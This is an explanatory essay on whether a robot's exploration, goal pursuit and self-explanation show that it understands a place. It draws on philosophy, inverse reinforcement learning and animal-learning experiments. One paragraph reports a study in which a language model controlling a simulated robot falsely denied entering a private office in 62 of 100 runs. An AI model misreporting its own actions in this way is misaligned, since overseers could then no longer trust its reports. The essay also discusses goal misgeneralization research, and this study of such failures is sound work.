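# Can a robot show that it understands a place by exploring it, acting on stated goals and explaining itself?

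## The test and the argument behind it

People explain one another's behaviour by goals and beliefs. For example, someone walks to the kitchen because she wants a mug and thinks the mugs are there. Philosophers of mind and AI researchers have long asked whether such explanations can be true of a machine, and what evidence would show that they are. The question is easier to study with a small subject. An apartment works well because a newcomer has to discover its layout and contents, and anyone can check them.

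In the apartment test, a robot arrives at the door of an apartment it has never entered, with no map or pictures of the place. An examiner asks it to bring a mug to the desk. The robot does not know where either is, so it explores. It goes down the hall, looks into a bedroom, passes a desk in the living room and reaches the kitchen. On the way, it says that it is trying to find a mug. It finds one in the kitchen and carries it to the desk. The examiner then asks why it went into the kitchen, and the robot explains. Finally, the examiner asks questions unrelated to the errand, such as "Is there a window in the bedroom?", which the robot must answer without going back to look.

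The scenario is an illustration, not an established benchmark, but robotics researchers have already worked on most of its stages. Hawes, Hanheide and colleagues (2010) presented Dora the Explorer, a mobile robot that started from an incomplete tour of an indoor space and explored to fill the gaps in its spatial knowledge. Facebook AI and Georgia Tech (2018) proposed Embodied Question Answering, a task in which a software agent receives a question, moves through a simulated environment to find the answer and gives it in plain language. Unlike that agent, the robot at the desk is asked about the bedroom window only after its walk, so it has to use information it kept from the walk or guess.

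Examiners could ask many other questions. *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (2025), a dataset of questions that people would ask a robot, includes how the robot knows that the food is ready, what it thinks cleaning a room involves, what it will do next and whether it enjoyed the task. An examiner can check an answer about the bedroom by going there. Much of the test's difficulty comes from answers that the examiner can't check this way, such as why the robot went to the kitchen.

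Robots can already do parts of this errand. In 2026 a team from Stanford University and Caltech showed HomeBody, a system in which OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra directs a humanoid robot. Berliner Zeitung's *Dieser KI-Roboter räumt eine fremde Küche auf* reports that the robot explored a kitchen it had never seen, while the system built a digital copy of the room that served as a memory for things out of view. When a person asked for some forgotten medicine without saying where it was, the robot searched its stored images, found the drawer and handed over the tablets. The team has shown two tasks so far, both in one laboratory kitchen. The robot maker Figure claims a wider trial. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* reports that Figure's robot tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 homes that the company had kept out of the training data. In a controlled comparison,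 Figure put the success rate for whole tasks at 56%, against 9% for a similar model without the same pretraining. These are the company's own figures and have not been independently peer reviewed. The next question is what we could conclude if a robot did the whole errand and talked sensibly about it afterwards.

### Goals, beliefs and two kinds of criterion

A goal is an internal state that represents an outcome and steers behaviour towards it. In the example, the outcome is the mug on the desk. A ball rolling downhill ends up at the bottom, but it has no goal because nothing in it represents the bottom. The robot's stated goal is the goal it says it is pursuing, whether someone gave it that goal or it formed the goal itself.

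A belief is an internal state that represents how things are and, together with a goal, guides action. It can be false. If the robot's goal is to fetch a mug that it believes is in the kitchen, it will go to the kitchen even if someone has since moved the mug. Philosophers say that goals and beliefs have intentionality, which means that they are about something, as the robot's belief is about the mug. The term does not refer specifically to doing things on purpose.

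One might set either a behavioural or a causal criterion for crediting a robot with such states. An examiner checks a behavioural criterion only by what the robot does and says. A causal criterion also requires that the state produce the behaviour. Suppose two robots each fetch a mug from the kitchen. The first has stored the mug's position, and this record and the request together cause it to go there. The second follows the left-hand wall until it bumps into something it can lift, while a separate program generates plausible remarks about mugs. If the wall happens to lead to the mug, both robots might meet the same behavioural criterion, but only the first meets the causal one.

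### Turing, Harnad and the coffee test

The best-known behavioural criterion is a conversation. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) called the question whether machines can think "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden players, one human and one a machine, and must identify the machine. Turing kept bodies out of the game to separate intellectual from physical capacities. The players may boast as much as they like, but the interrogator "cannot demand practical demonstrations". Turing also likened the game to the viva voce, an oral examination that tests whether a candidate understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion".

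The last stage of the apartment test is also a viva, but the robot has to gather the subject matter beforehand by moving around the apartment, and the examiner can check its answers by going to look. A fluent robot that never left the hall could discuss bedrooms in general, but it could only guess which wall of this bedroom has the window. The robot also does not have to pass for a human, so slow answers and odd phrasing do not count against it.

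In *Other Bodies, Other Minds*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (1991) argued that the test should involve the body more, because people don't only write messages but also recognise, handle and describe things. The candidate in his Total Turing Test is therefore a robot, which must do everything real people can do in the world of objects and people, in a way that people cannot distinguish from a real person's behaviour. One of his reasons was that some words must get their meaning from interactions with things, since someone who tried to learn a language from a dictionary alone would only go from one meaningless string to the next. Harnad was also answering the philosopher John Searle, who had imagined a man producing faultless Chinese messages by following rules, without understanding any Chinese.

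The apartment test keeps Harnad's link between words and things, since a robot given the word "mug" has to find a mug with its camera and reach it with its hand. But it is much smaller than Harnad's full robotic test. *Minds, Machines and Turing* ranks tests from "toy" fragments of what people can do (t1), through the pen-pal conversation (T2) and the full robotic test (T3), to a test that also requires matching internal workings (T4). A single errand with some questions belongs at t1. Harnad distrusts such fragments, and compares settling for one to devising laws of motion for only some motions of some objects. Any number of wrong laws would fit those cases, and most would never extend to the rest.

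The test most similar to the apartment test began as a remark by Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, that no robot would ever walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. At a University of Tennessee workshop on how to measure progress towards artificial general intelligence, one participant turned the remark into a test, and Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting* gives the rules. The robot has to knock, explain itself to a householder who has no connection with its makers, come in when invited, find the kitchen and the supplies, make coffee to the householder's taste and serve it in another room. It may ask questions but gets no physical help. The proposal includes an argument that the only economical way to pass is to build a robot that can learn any similar chore, because a team that wanted only the coffee would do better to build a coffee machine into the robot than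 to program every movement for every kitchen. Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* (2009) discussed the test in connection with tool use in early hominids, and the Queensland Brain Institute now calls it a well-known benchmark in robotics.

In the coffee test, the householder judges the coffee, and the robot talks to get through the door and to find out how the householder likes it. The apartment test puts more emphasis on why the robot went where it did and what it learned that the errand didn't require. *Steps Toward Super Intelligence II, Beyond the Turing Test*, by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, comes closer to the apartment test. It proposes replacing Turing's game with a robot that looks after an old person at home for years. The robot may arrive with any amount of general knowledge about homes and the elderly, but it has to learn the details of this house and this person. When it faces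 a hard choice, such as whether to tell the children about something their father asked it to keep quiet, people will expect it to explain how it weighed the considerations on each side. Brooks treats such explanations as part of doing the job well, but he does not ask how anyone would establish that they are true.

### Why behaviour alone is risky evidence

All these tests rely on what the candidate does and says. Aaron Sloman, then at the University of Sussex, gave a reason for wanting more in his 1985 paper *What Enables a Machine to Understand?* Daniel Dennett had argued that people may treat any machine or organism as having beliefs and desires if doing so makes its behaviour easier to predict or explain. Sloman replied that doing this on purely behavioural grounds is "potentially risky", because the same behaviour can be produced in quite different ways. For example, a programmer with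 extraordinary foresight might store an answer to every question the examiners were going to ask, and the machine would pass. Yet no finite set of tests can establish that a machine has the powers a wider range of possible tests would require. If a person understands, indefinitely many statements are true about what she would have said or done in other circumstances, and those statements need not be true of the machine. Anyone who relies on the machine because it has worked so far, without knowing why, may get a nasty surprise. Sloman concluded that one has to look at how the machine works and ask whether its design gives a reliable basis for coping with situations that nobody anticipated.

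Sloman argues first that past success gives little reason to trust a machine in new cases. A convinced behaviourist can accept this and simply ask for more tests. Sloman also argues that mental words do not refer to actual behaviour, and that how the behaviour arises is relevant to whether they apply. The behaviourist will reject that. The first argument already limits what the apartment test can show, because one errand and a dozen questions are a very small sample. And if the test is meant to show that goals and beliefs cause what the robot does, behaviour on a single run can be evidence for that claim but cannot make it true.

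Harnad would object to adding a causal condition. He expects the Total Turing Test to be demanding enough without a look inside the machine, because the more a robot can do, the fewer mechanisms could produce its performance. He may be right about a robot that can do everything people do, but the apartment test covers only a fraction of that, and many mechanisms could enable a robot to fetch one mug. A causal condition rules out some of the mechanisms that a fuller test would have excluded. An examiner can sometimes check such a condition without opening the robot up, by making an intervention, which means changing one factor while holding the others fixed and seeing how the behaviour changes.

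### The seven premises

With a causal condition added, the argument from the apartment test to understanding has seven premises.

1. Fit: the robot's behaviour fits the stated goal better than rival descriptions. "It is fetching a mug" does better than "it is visiting every room" or "it is picking up the first thing it can lift".
2. Cause: changing the goal changes the behaviour accordingly. If the examiner asks for a towel instead, and everything else stays the same, the robot looks for a towel.
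3. Belief: the robot's actions depend on information about the apartment. If that information is wrong, the robot goes wrong in the matching way.
4. Learning: the robot acquired that information in the apartment.
5. Report: what the robot says comes from the states that drive its actions.
6. Content: those states are about the apartment, and the goals are the robot's own.
7. Understanding: to have such states is to understand the place.

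Experiments can provide direct evidence about the first five. The last two also depend on what one takes aboutness and understanding to be, which more runs of the robot will not settle.

The mug example is a weak test of Learning. Most mugs are in kitchens and most bedrooms have windows, so a robot with ordinary knowledge of homes could head for the kitchen and say "yes" about the window without having learned anything about this one. Alper Canberk of the firm Sunday Robotics makes a related distinction in WFTV's *Home robots still struggle with real-world navigation and tasks*. He says a model may have learned structure that transfers to a new home, or it may be exploiting its familiarity with homes it has seen. He adds that, for a job across several rooms, a robot needs a durable representation of the home it is in. An apartment with its mugs in the hall cupboard and a bedroom without a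 window would be a better test than a typical one.

Report needs its own premise because a robot can have the information and still say something else. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) put language models in control of a simulated robot in everyday situations. In 62 of 100 simulations, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office although it knew or suspected that it had. The researchers designed the situations to bring out failures, so the number does not estimate how often this would happen in use. But it is enough to show that good evidence for Belief is not necessarily good evidence for Report.

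Content combines two claims, that the robot's states are about the apartment and that the information matters to the robot, and one can be true without the other. Sloman gives some support to the first. In the simplest case, a symbol refers to a thing, for a given machine, when the symbol makes the machine's activities involve that thing. For objects outside the machine, some causal link, through sensors or an informant, has to tie the symbol to this world. Otherwise the machine could only have thoughts about some possible world of the same general kind. A robot that has seen the mug has such a link. Sloman is stricter about the second claim, which requires the machine to have desires and preferences of its own, and mechanisms that create and change its motives. Without them it might still understand well enough to be an "utterly slavish servant". The robot in the example got its errand from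 the examiner, so by this standard it could meet the first half of the premise but not the second.

Sloman and Harnad disagree about understanding, and the robot's performance cannot resolve their disagreement. Sloman thinks the ordinary word covers a cluster of capacities, and that different people, animals and machines have different subsets of them. He considers it a mistake to ask which capacities are necessary for real understanding. On his view, a successful robot has some of them, and the useful result is a statement of which ones. Harnad thinks there is a further fact about whether the robot understands. He argues that unless there is something it is like to be the robot, there is no difference between states that are really about the apartment and states that merely function as if they were. He also argues that no test, however large, can guarantee that a candidate has a mind.

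## Reading goals off behaviour

The first premise, Fit, requires "it is fetching a mug" to describe the robot's behaviour better than rival descriptions do. An examiner gets little evidence of this from watching one smooth trip to the kitchen, but she gets more if she obstructs the robot. Suppose she shuts the door between the hall and the kitchen. The robot tries the door, then goes round through the living room. She knocks the mug out of its hand, and it picks the mug up again. The robot stops once the mug is on the desk.

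The robot persisted until a particular outcome came about, found another means when the usual one failed, and corrected itself after a disturbance. People commonly take such behaviour as a sign of a goal. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow based their account of purpose on correction. Signals from the target keep changing a target-seeking torpedo's course and so reduce its error. A gun can serve someone's purpose, but nothing in the way it works is directed at a target. The torpedo's correction is an example of negative feedback, which the three thought allowed scientists to study purpose in animals and machines in the same terms. By that standard a household thermostat has a purpose too, so the standard may be too generous.

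### What a thermostat wants

The AI pioneer John McCarthy argued in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) that it is legitimate to say a machine believes or wants something when this gives the same information about the machine as it would about a person. Saying so is useful when it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine. Even a programmer who has the complete program may need to describe it in terms of beliefs and wants, because she usually can't observe its current state, and simulating it together with its surroundings may be far too slow. She can often find a fault by asking which false belief would produce it.

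McCarthy proposed writing out a scheme that assigns sentences to the machine's internal states, then criticising the scheme as a whole. He did not define belief by behaviour, because one mental state can stop another from showing, as when politeness hides a low opinion. In a good scheme the beliefs are mostly consistent, include the obvious consequences of one another and change for a reason, such as a new observation. Beliefs of the form "It would be good if ..." are the machine's goals, and it should mostly do what it believes will achieve them. It should also believe what it says, unless we ascribe a goal that involves lying. The scheme should ascribe no more than it needs to, which is why we don't ascribe beliefs to stones.

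The simplest scheme gives a thermostat three possible beliefs (the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. McCarthy conceded that this adds little to our understanding of thermostats and that he insisted on it partly to provoke. But he also applied such descriptions to the heating in his own house. When it got too hot upstairs, he asked whether the upstairs thermostat wrongly believed that it was cold there, or the furnace thermostat wrongly believed that the water was cold. In fact, a controller had tried to turn off the hot water but couldn't because a valve was stuck, and neither thermostat was mistaken.

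Dennett, whose view Sloman called risky, held that a system has goals and beliefs if its behaviour can be predicted well by taking what he called the intentional stance. This means assuming that the system is rational, working out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicting that it will act accordingly. One could also predict the system from physics, or from what its designers built it to do. The design is enough for a thermostat, since anyone who knows at what temperature the switch closes can predict all of its behaviour. Few people could trace the code of a chess program, but any chess player can predict that it will save its queen. The apartment robot is more like the chess program. An examiner who knows nothing about its software can assume that it wants a mug and thinks the mugs are in the kitchen, and predict that it will go round by the living room when the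 door is shut.

A stricter test would separate the robot from the thermostat. Allen (2001), in *Intentionality*, suggests asking whether a system can distinguish what its internal state represents from how things are. If someone bends a thermostat's metal coil by hand, the heating responds as if the temperature had changed, and the thermostat cannot detect the error. People can doubt what they see and check it by touch. A robot might do something similar if it reached for a mug printed on a poster, felt paper and carried on to the kitchen. Allen offers this test as a starting point for research rather than a definition. The test is mainly about representation, but representing an outcome is half of having a goal.

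### The wasp and the laser

Philosophers often use the digger wasp *Sphex*, which stocks its burrow with paralysed crickets, as an example of behaviour that only looks purposeful. As they usually tell it, the wasp leaves a cricket at the entrance, goes in to inspect the burrow, comes out and drags the cricket inside. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches away during the inspection, the wasp brings it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. It may do this dozens of times. The repetition suggests that the inspection, which looked like sensible preparation, is a routine response to a cricket at the entrance.

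Fred Keijzer examined the anecdote's history in *The Sphex Story* (2013) and found that cognitive scientists had kept repeating a version much tidier than the evidence. Jean-Henri Fabre, the naturalist who did the early experiments, had found that some wasps broke the pattern after a few trials and dragged the cricket straight in. The wasp is therefore a doubtful example of mindless routine, but the experimental method was sound. Moving the cricket separates the routine from its usual result, and only then can an observer see which of the two the animal follows. Fabre's mixed results are a reason to try the same disturbance on more than one individual.

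*The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (Scott Alexander, 2011) describes an invented robot, so its mechanism is known. It rolls forward, sweeps its camera around and fires a laser wherever the blue in the image passes a threshold. An onlooker would conclude that its goal is to eliminate blue objects. But in a room where a grey projector casts a blue hologram, the robot fires at the hologram on every visit and never at the projector. If someone fits a lens that inverts the colours, the robot does nothing to stop them, and afterwards it shoots yellow things.

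An observer could still attribute a goal to the robot by changing it to something like "reduce whatever looks blue to the present camera, except for holograms". Alexander rejects this as overfitting, since it adjusts the goal to match whatever the robot has just done. He concludes that the robot is "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer". He also imagines adding a side module with human-level intelligence but no access to the robot's program. The module watches the robot shoot and concludes, as the onlooker did, that it is trying to get rid of blue. Even if the module learns all about holograms, the robot goes on shooting as before. If a module like that did the talking in the apartment test, its explanations would be guesses based on watching the robot, as an onlooker's would be.

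The hologram alone does not settle whether the laser robot has a goal, because a machine can have a goal and pursue it badly. A thermostat with a lamp beside it lets the rest of the room go cold, but we would normally say that it is regulating the temperature badly, not that it was never regulating it. The better reason to deny the laser robot a goal is that nothing in its program represents a world with less blue in it. A reader who commented on the post described a second robot that behaves the same way but models the world as a grid of coloured cells, predicts that shooting a blue cell will change its colour, and prefers there to be no blue cells. By the definition used here, only the second robot has a goal, but an observer could not tell the two apart by their behaviour.

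### One trip, three goals

Even if we assume that the apartment robot has a goal, its behaviour may not reveal which one. Suppose the kitchen contains both a mug and a charger, the bedroom is warm, and the robot heads for the kitchen. The examiner initially considers the mug, the charger and warmth equally likely goals. She estimates that the robot would head for the kitchen with probability 0.9 if it wanted the mug or the charger, and 0.1 if it wanted warmth. She applies Bayes' rule by multiplying each starting probability by the matching estimate and rescaling the results to add up to 1. The mug and the charger each get 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1), or about 0.47, and warmth gets about 0.05. She has nearly ruled out warmth, but neither this trip nor ten more identical ones would help her tell whether the robot wants the mug or the charger.

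A different trip would help show whether the robot is trying to reach the charger. She moves the charger to the living room, lets the robot see it there and sends the robot off again from the hall. It still heads for the kitchen.

| Goal | Chance of heading for the kitchen, first trip | Probability after first trip | Chance of heading for the kitchen, second trip | Probability after second trip |
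|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.9 | 0.89 |
| Charger | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Warmth | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The second trip helps only if the robot knows that the charger has moved. Otherwise, a robot that wanted the charger would still go to the kitchen, and the examiner would learn nothing new about its goal. She is always estimating the robot's goals and beliefs together. The calculation also gives no probability to goals she left off the list, such as getting onto the tiled floor.

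Any goal can explain any action if we assume enough extra beliefs. Allen discusses an example from the philosopher Alexander Rosenberg, in which someone lights a cigarette because he believes that the theory of relativity is false. He thinks that someone has asked him whether it is true, and that people who speak the questioner's language light up to signal dissent. Such explanations can also be circular. If Joe's umbrella is our only evidence that he expects rain, his expecting rain doesn't explain why he is carrying it. Allen answers that we normally have other evidence, such as Joe warning his friends or putting his houseplants out in the yard. We also know something about what a creature can perceive and what has happened to it, which rules out most of the strange hypotheses. For example, a robot with no temperature sensor is unlikely to be looking for warmth, though the examiner learns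 about the missing sensor from the robot's specifications and not from watching it walk.

Mathematical results show how much reading goals off behaviour depends on outside knowledge of this kind. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell asked which rewards would make an observed way of acting the best one available, where a reward is a number for how good a situation is. Many different rewards do, including the trivial one that gives every situation in the apartment the same value, because then any route the robot takes is as good as any other. To get a useful answer, Ng and Russell had to add preferences of their own, such as favouring rewards under which the observed actions beat the alternatives by a wide margin.

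*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, drops the earlier assumption that the agent acts optimally. An observer then knows neither what the agent wants nor how it turns its wants into actions. The robot may want the mug on the desk and plan well. It may want to keep the mug off the desk but always pick the worst action for that purpose. Or it may want nothing and run through a fixed routine. All three produce the same trip. Choosing the simplest combination doesn't solve the problem, because Armstrong and Mindermann showed that the absurd ones can be about as simple as the sensible one. More footage doesn't help either, since each combination fits everything the robot would ever do. The observer has to assume something about what the robot wants or how well it plans.

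Experiments on behaviour can, in principle, identify an agent's goal if the assumptions are strong enough. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists these assumptions from earlier work: the agent sees everything relevant, maximises its utility and generalises perfectly to new environments, and the observer can design those environments and test the agent in them. Arghal and colleagues doubt that language-model agents meet these conditions. The apartment test deliberately breaks the first condition, because the robot has to start without knowing the place, but it can meet the last, because the examiner is free to move the furniture.

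Fit can still be defended. It only requires the stated goal to beat its serious rivals, and we can dismiss the perverse planner because we know how people build robots. But someone who defends Fit should say which rivals she considered, which the experiment ruled out and which she ruled out beforehand.

### The agent that ran past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) reports a well-known experiment that shows how easily a serious rival explanation of behaviour can go unnoticed. The researchers trained agents on CoinRun, a platform video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles and monsters. Its levels are computer-generated, so the agents had to learn to cope with layouts they had not seen. They were rewarded for collecting a coin, which in training always lay at the far right end of the level. Anyone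 watching would have said that the agents were going for the coin.

The researchers then put the coin in other places. The agents still dodged the obstacles competently, but they often ran past the coin to the end of the level. The researchers counted these runs separately from those in which an agent died or got stuck. This matters because an agent that falls into a pit may have been trying to reach the coin, but if it runs skilfully past an easy coin, the coin was probably not its goal. When the researchers also moved the coin in some of the training levels, the agents ran past it less often, and less often still as they changed more levels.

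Even after this test, "it wants to reach the end of the level" is only the leading description, and "it keeps going right" would explain much the same runs. The apartment robot could raise a similar problem if the mugs were always in the kitchen in the homes where it was trained. It could say "I am looking for a mug" and do everything right while only trying to reach the kitchen. An examiner could check for this by putting a mug on the hall table.

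### Putting a number on it

Several researchers have tried to measure how well a goal fits an agent's behaviour. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a score. In their example, a mouse has cheese either to its left or to its right and moves towards it 80% of the time. They assume the mouse values getting the cheese at +1 and missing it at −1. For each level of success the mouse could have, they find the most random prediction of its moves that gives that level, so that they assume nothing else about the mouse. They then compare the best-fitting of these predictions with a coin toss. With natural logarithms, the best prediction scores 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or about −0.50, and the coin toss scores log 0.5, or about −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness towards the cheese. A mouse that always got the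 cheese would score 0.69.

A mouse that always ran away from the target would also score highly, because the score measures how unlikely it is that the result was an accident, and consistent avoidance is unlikely to be accidental. MacDermott and colleagues also tried the measure on a small grid in which an agent has to reach a corner without being blown off a cliff. The agent's score for aiming at the target fell as they enlarged it from one square to four, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence of trying to reach it. By the same reasoning, a robot that finds a mug in an apartment with mugs in every room gives very little evidence that it was looking for one.

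The measure has limits because it is based on behaviour. If the mug and the charger are always in the same room, and the model records only which room the robot enters, both goals get the same score. An outcome left out of the model can't get a high score. Any agent that acts predictably gets the maximum score for the "goal" of doing exactly what it does. Scores can also change with the setting. Two almost identical agents may get very different scores if a different first step takes them into different parts of the environment. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions might separate true goals from those that happen to fit in one setting.

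A low score might also mean that the agent is not very capable. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) try to remove this confusion in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* by measuring how much of its ability a model uses. Their score is the model's improvement over random choice divided by the improvement it would achieve if it used its abilities fully. In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, which it can measure as often as it likes, though each measurement is noisy. The researchers first test how accurately the model estimates a height when that is its only job, then calculate how tall its towers would be if it used that ability fully. With invented numbers, if random towers average 15 cm, full use of its ability would give 17 cm and the model's towers average 16.5 cm, the model scores 1.5 / 2, or 0.75.

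Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025, all since superseded. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements when finding the heights of blocks was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and then built a poor tower without doing so. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat, but it still did much less than it could have. The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, which is some evidence that the score measures a stable trait. But the score only measures how well a model pursues the goal in the prompt. A low-scoring model might have been faithfully pursuing another goal, such as finishing quickly, that its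 developers had trained into it. The same doubt would apply to a robot that reported no mugs in the kitchen after only a glance.

Arghal and colleagues found a more specific competing influence. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, a complete text map of a small grid and told it to walk to a goal square. Rotating or mirroring the grid made no significant difference to its performance. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. On grids with two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, it collected the key in 67.3% of runs. The researchers conjecture that the model had learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games, and that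 this competed with the instruction. "It is going to the goal square" is still the best short description of the model's behaviour, but it leaves out the tendency to go for the key, which shows mainly in the model's mistakes.

A wrong move can also be a sensible one if the model's map is wrong. The same team trained a classifier to decode, from the model's internal activity, where the model placed itself and the goal. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded grid. An examiner who judged such a model only against the true layout would underrate how well its behaviour fits the goal. However, the researchers leave open whether the decoded map guided the moves. In preliminary tests, editing the internal activity changed the model's choices only when they edited every layer at once.

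## Showing that a goal causes the behaviour

A robot could have a goal that plays no part in what it does. For example, it might store the request for a mug but go to the kitchen only because all its trips start there. The second premise, Cause, rules this out by requiring the behaviour to change with the goal.

The philosopher James Woodward defined causation in similar terms in *Making Things Happen* (2003). On his account, one factor causes another if some possible intervention on the first would change the second, or its probability, while other relevant factors stay fixed. The intervention must affect the second factor only through the first, and must not coincide with another cause of the second. Suppose the examiner asks for a towel instead of a mug, but walks to the bathroom door as she speaks. If the robot goes to the bathroom, she can't tell whether it went to get the towel or was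 following her.

Even if she stands still, she changes the goal only indirectly, by changing the request. This is a fair way to intervene on the goal if the request affects the robot's route only through the goal. But the word "towel" might trigger the route to the bathroom without the robot representing a towel. Psychologists had a similar problem with rats, and some of their solutions apply to robots.

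### Two conditions for explaining an action

A rat that presses a lever for food might do so because it wants food and believes pressing brings it. Or past food rewards might have strengthened a link between seeing the lever and pressing it, so that the rat now presses whenever the lever is there. Psychologists call the first goal-directed behaviour and the second a habit, and the two look the same during ordinary training.

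In *The Intentionality of Animal Action* (1990), the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson argued that we should explain an animal's action by belief and desire only if experiments show that it depends on both. The animal must act because it believes that the action brings about an outcome and because it wants that outcome. A rat has no reason to press a food lever unless it is hungry and knows what the lever does. Observers of animals have to work out wants and beliefs together, as Bennett argued in *How to read minds in behavior* (1991), and so does the examiner who moved the charger. An experimenter therefore has to vary both.

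Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, explain why a researcher should use unusual conditions to test whether a goal causes an animal's behaviour. Evolution may have fitted the animal so well to its natural surroundings that even a reflex looks rational there. The researcher can tell a reflex from a goal-directed action only when the animal's actions stop having their usual effects. Training can likewise make a robot's habits look rational if it has only seen homes with mugs in the kitchen.

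### Making the outcome unwanted

Psychologists test for the desire by outcome devaluation. They make an outcome unwanted, then check whether the action that used to produce it declines without new practice. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) did this with hungry rats in four steps.

1. The rats learned to press a lever for one type of food. They also received a second type of food that did not depend on pressing.
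2. The researchers gave the experimental group an aversion to the food they had earned, and the control group an aversion to the free food. They did this by making the rats ill after eating it.
3. Both groups could press the lever again, but it no longer delivered any food. Psychologists call this an extinction test.
4. The researchers made the lever work again, to check that the two aversions were equally strong.

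In the extinction test, the rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than those with an aversion to the free food. Illness alone can't explain this, because both groups had been ill. The rats also couldn't have learned during the test that pressing led to food they disliked, because pressing produced no food. The rats averse to the earned food had learned at the lever that pressing brought this food, and separately that the food was bad. To press less, they had to combine these two facts. A link between lever and movement alone contains no information about food, so an aversion to the food would not weaken it.

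The rats in such experiments usually press less when the food loses its value, but they don't stop altogether. According to the lecture notes *The Minor Puzzle about Habitual Processes*, this is puzzling because a habit should not weaken when the food loses its value, and a goal-directed action should not continue. The notes' explanation is that both processes can guide the same action at once. An examiner should expect a similar mixture in a robot, and ask how much of its behaviour depends on the goal.

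Later experiments often use fullness instead of illness. In *A thalamocortical circuit for updating action-outcome associations*, rats first learned two actions, each for a different food. They then had an hour to eat up to 15 g of one food, followed by ten minutes in which they could perform both actions but neither was rewarded. The researchers repeated the test with the other food, so each rat served as its own comparison. They also checked afterwards that the rats ate less of the food they had just had. Without that check, a rat that kept working for that food might still have been hungry for it.

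### Why a failed test proves less

A rat's behaviour may stay the same even when its desires cause it, because the experimenter has not changed those desires as she thinks she has. Dickinson and Gerard Dawson found that switching rats from hunger to thirst changed their behaviour only if they had already consumed the sugar solution and food pellets while thirsty. Heyes and Dickinson point out that one might expect a hungry rat's desire for sugar solution to change as soon as it becomes thirsty instead. A researcher who did not first let the rats consume both while thirsty would wrongly conclude that their desires had nothing to do with their behaviour.

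In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) taught thirsty rats to do two things in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, for sugar solution. Eight rats were given an injection that made them ill straight after a session with the sugar, and eight were given it six hours later, too late to put them off the sugar. In an unrewarded test the next day, the rats injected straight away performed the second action less often than the delayed group, but the first action just as often. In another experiment, rats that had tasted the sugar again after the illness also performed the first action less. Balleine and colleagues concluded that actions far from the reward depend on a value the animal has learned by experience, while those close to it respond more directly to the illness.

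The apartment robot might likewise keep walking to the kitchen after the examiner has made the mug unwanted, but leave the mug on the shelf. An examiner who counted only trips to the kitchen would miss this change, so she should record what the robot does at each stage.

### When practice turns into habit

Long practice can remove the sensitivity to devaluation. Nelson's doctoral thesis, *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats* (2006), describes the main experiment, by Christopher Adams in 1982. Rats earned either 100 or 500 rewards, one for every press. Adams then gave half of each group an aversion to the reward and tested all the rats while pressing produced no food. Among the rats that had earned 100 rewards, those with the aversion pressed much less than the others. Among the rats that had earned 500, those with the aversion pressed about as much as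 the others. When pressing produced the food again, the aversion reduced pressing in both groups, so the heavily trained rats had kept pressing in the earlier test even though they disliked the food.

Adams found that repetition only partly explains why habits form. In a further experiment, rats pressed about 500 times for only 100 rewards. Rats that did this over two days still responded to the devaluation, while those that took ten days did not. Rats that received many of their rewards without pressing also became insensitive to it. Nelson reports that habits also formed faster when rewards became available after an interval of time than when they depended on the number of presses. When rewards depend on the number of presses, pressing faster brings more food, so the rat has constant evidence that its action makes a difference.

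However, when Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla trained rats on several actions and rewards, the actions stayed sensitive to devaluation even after long practice. Dickinson and colleagues suggested that with several actions, the rats kept noticing the relation between what they did and what they got. If robots are similar, one trained on a single errand might be more likely to run a fixed routine than one trained on many. But a rat's practice and a network's training are different processes, so this is only a reason to test robots trained in both ways.

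Researchers have had trouble producing such habits in people. One early study reported that long training made people insensitive to devaluation, but in 2018 Sanne de Wit and colleagues described five failed attempts to show this, including two attempts to replicate the original study. There are at least two possible explanations: people may have remained goal-directed, or the tests may have failed to detect their habits.

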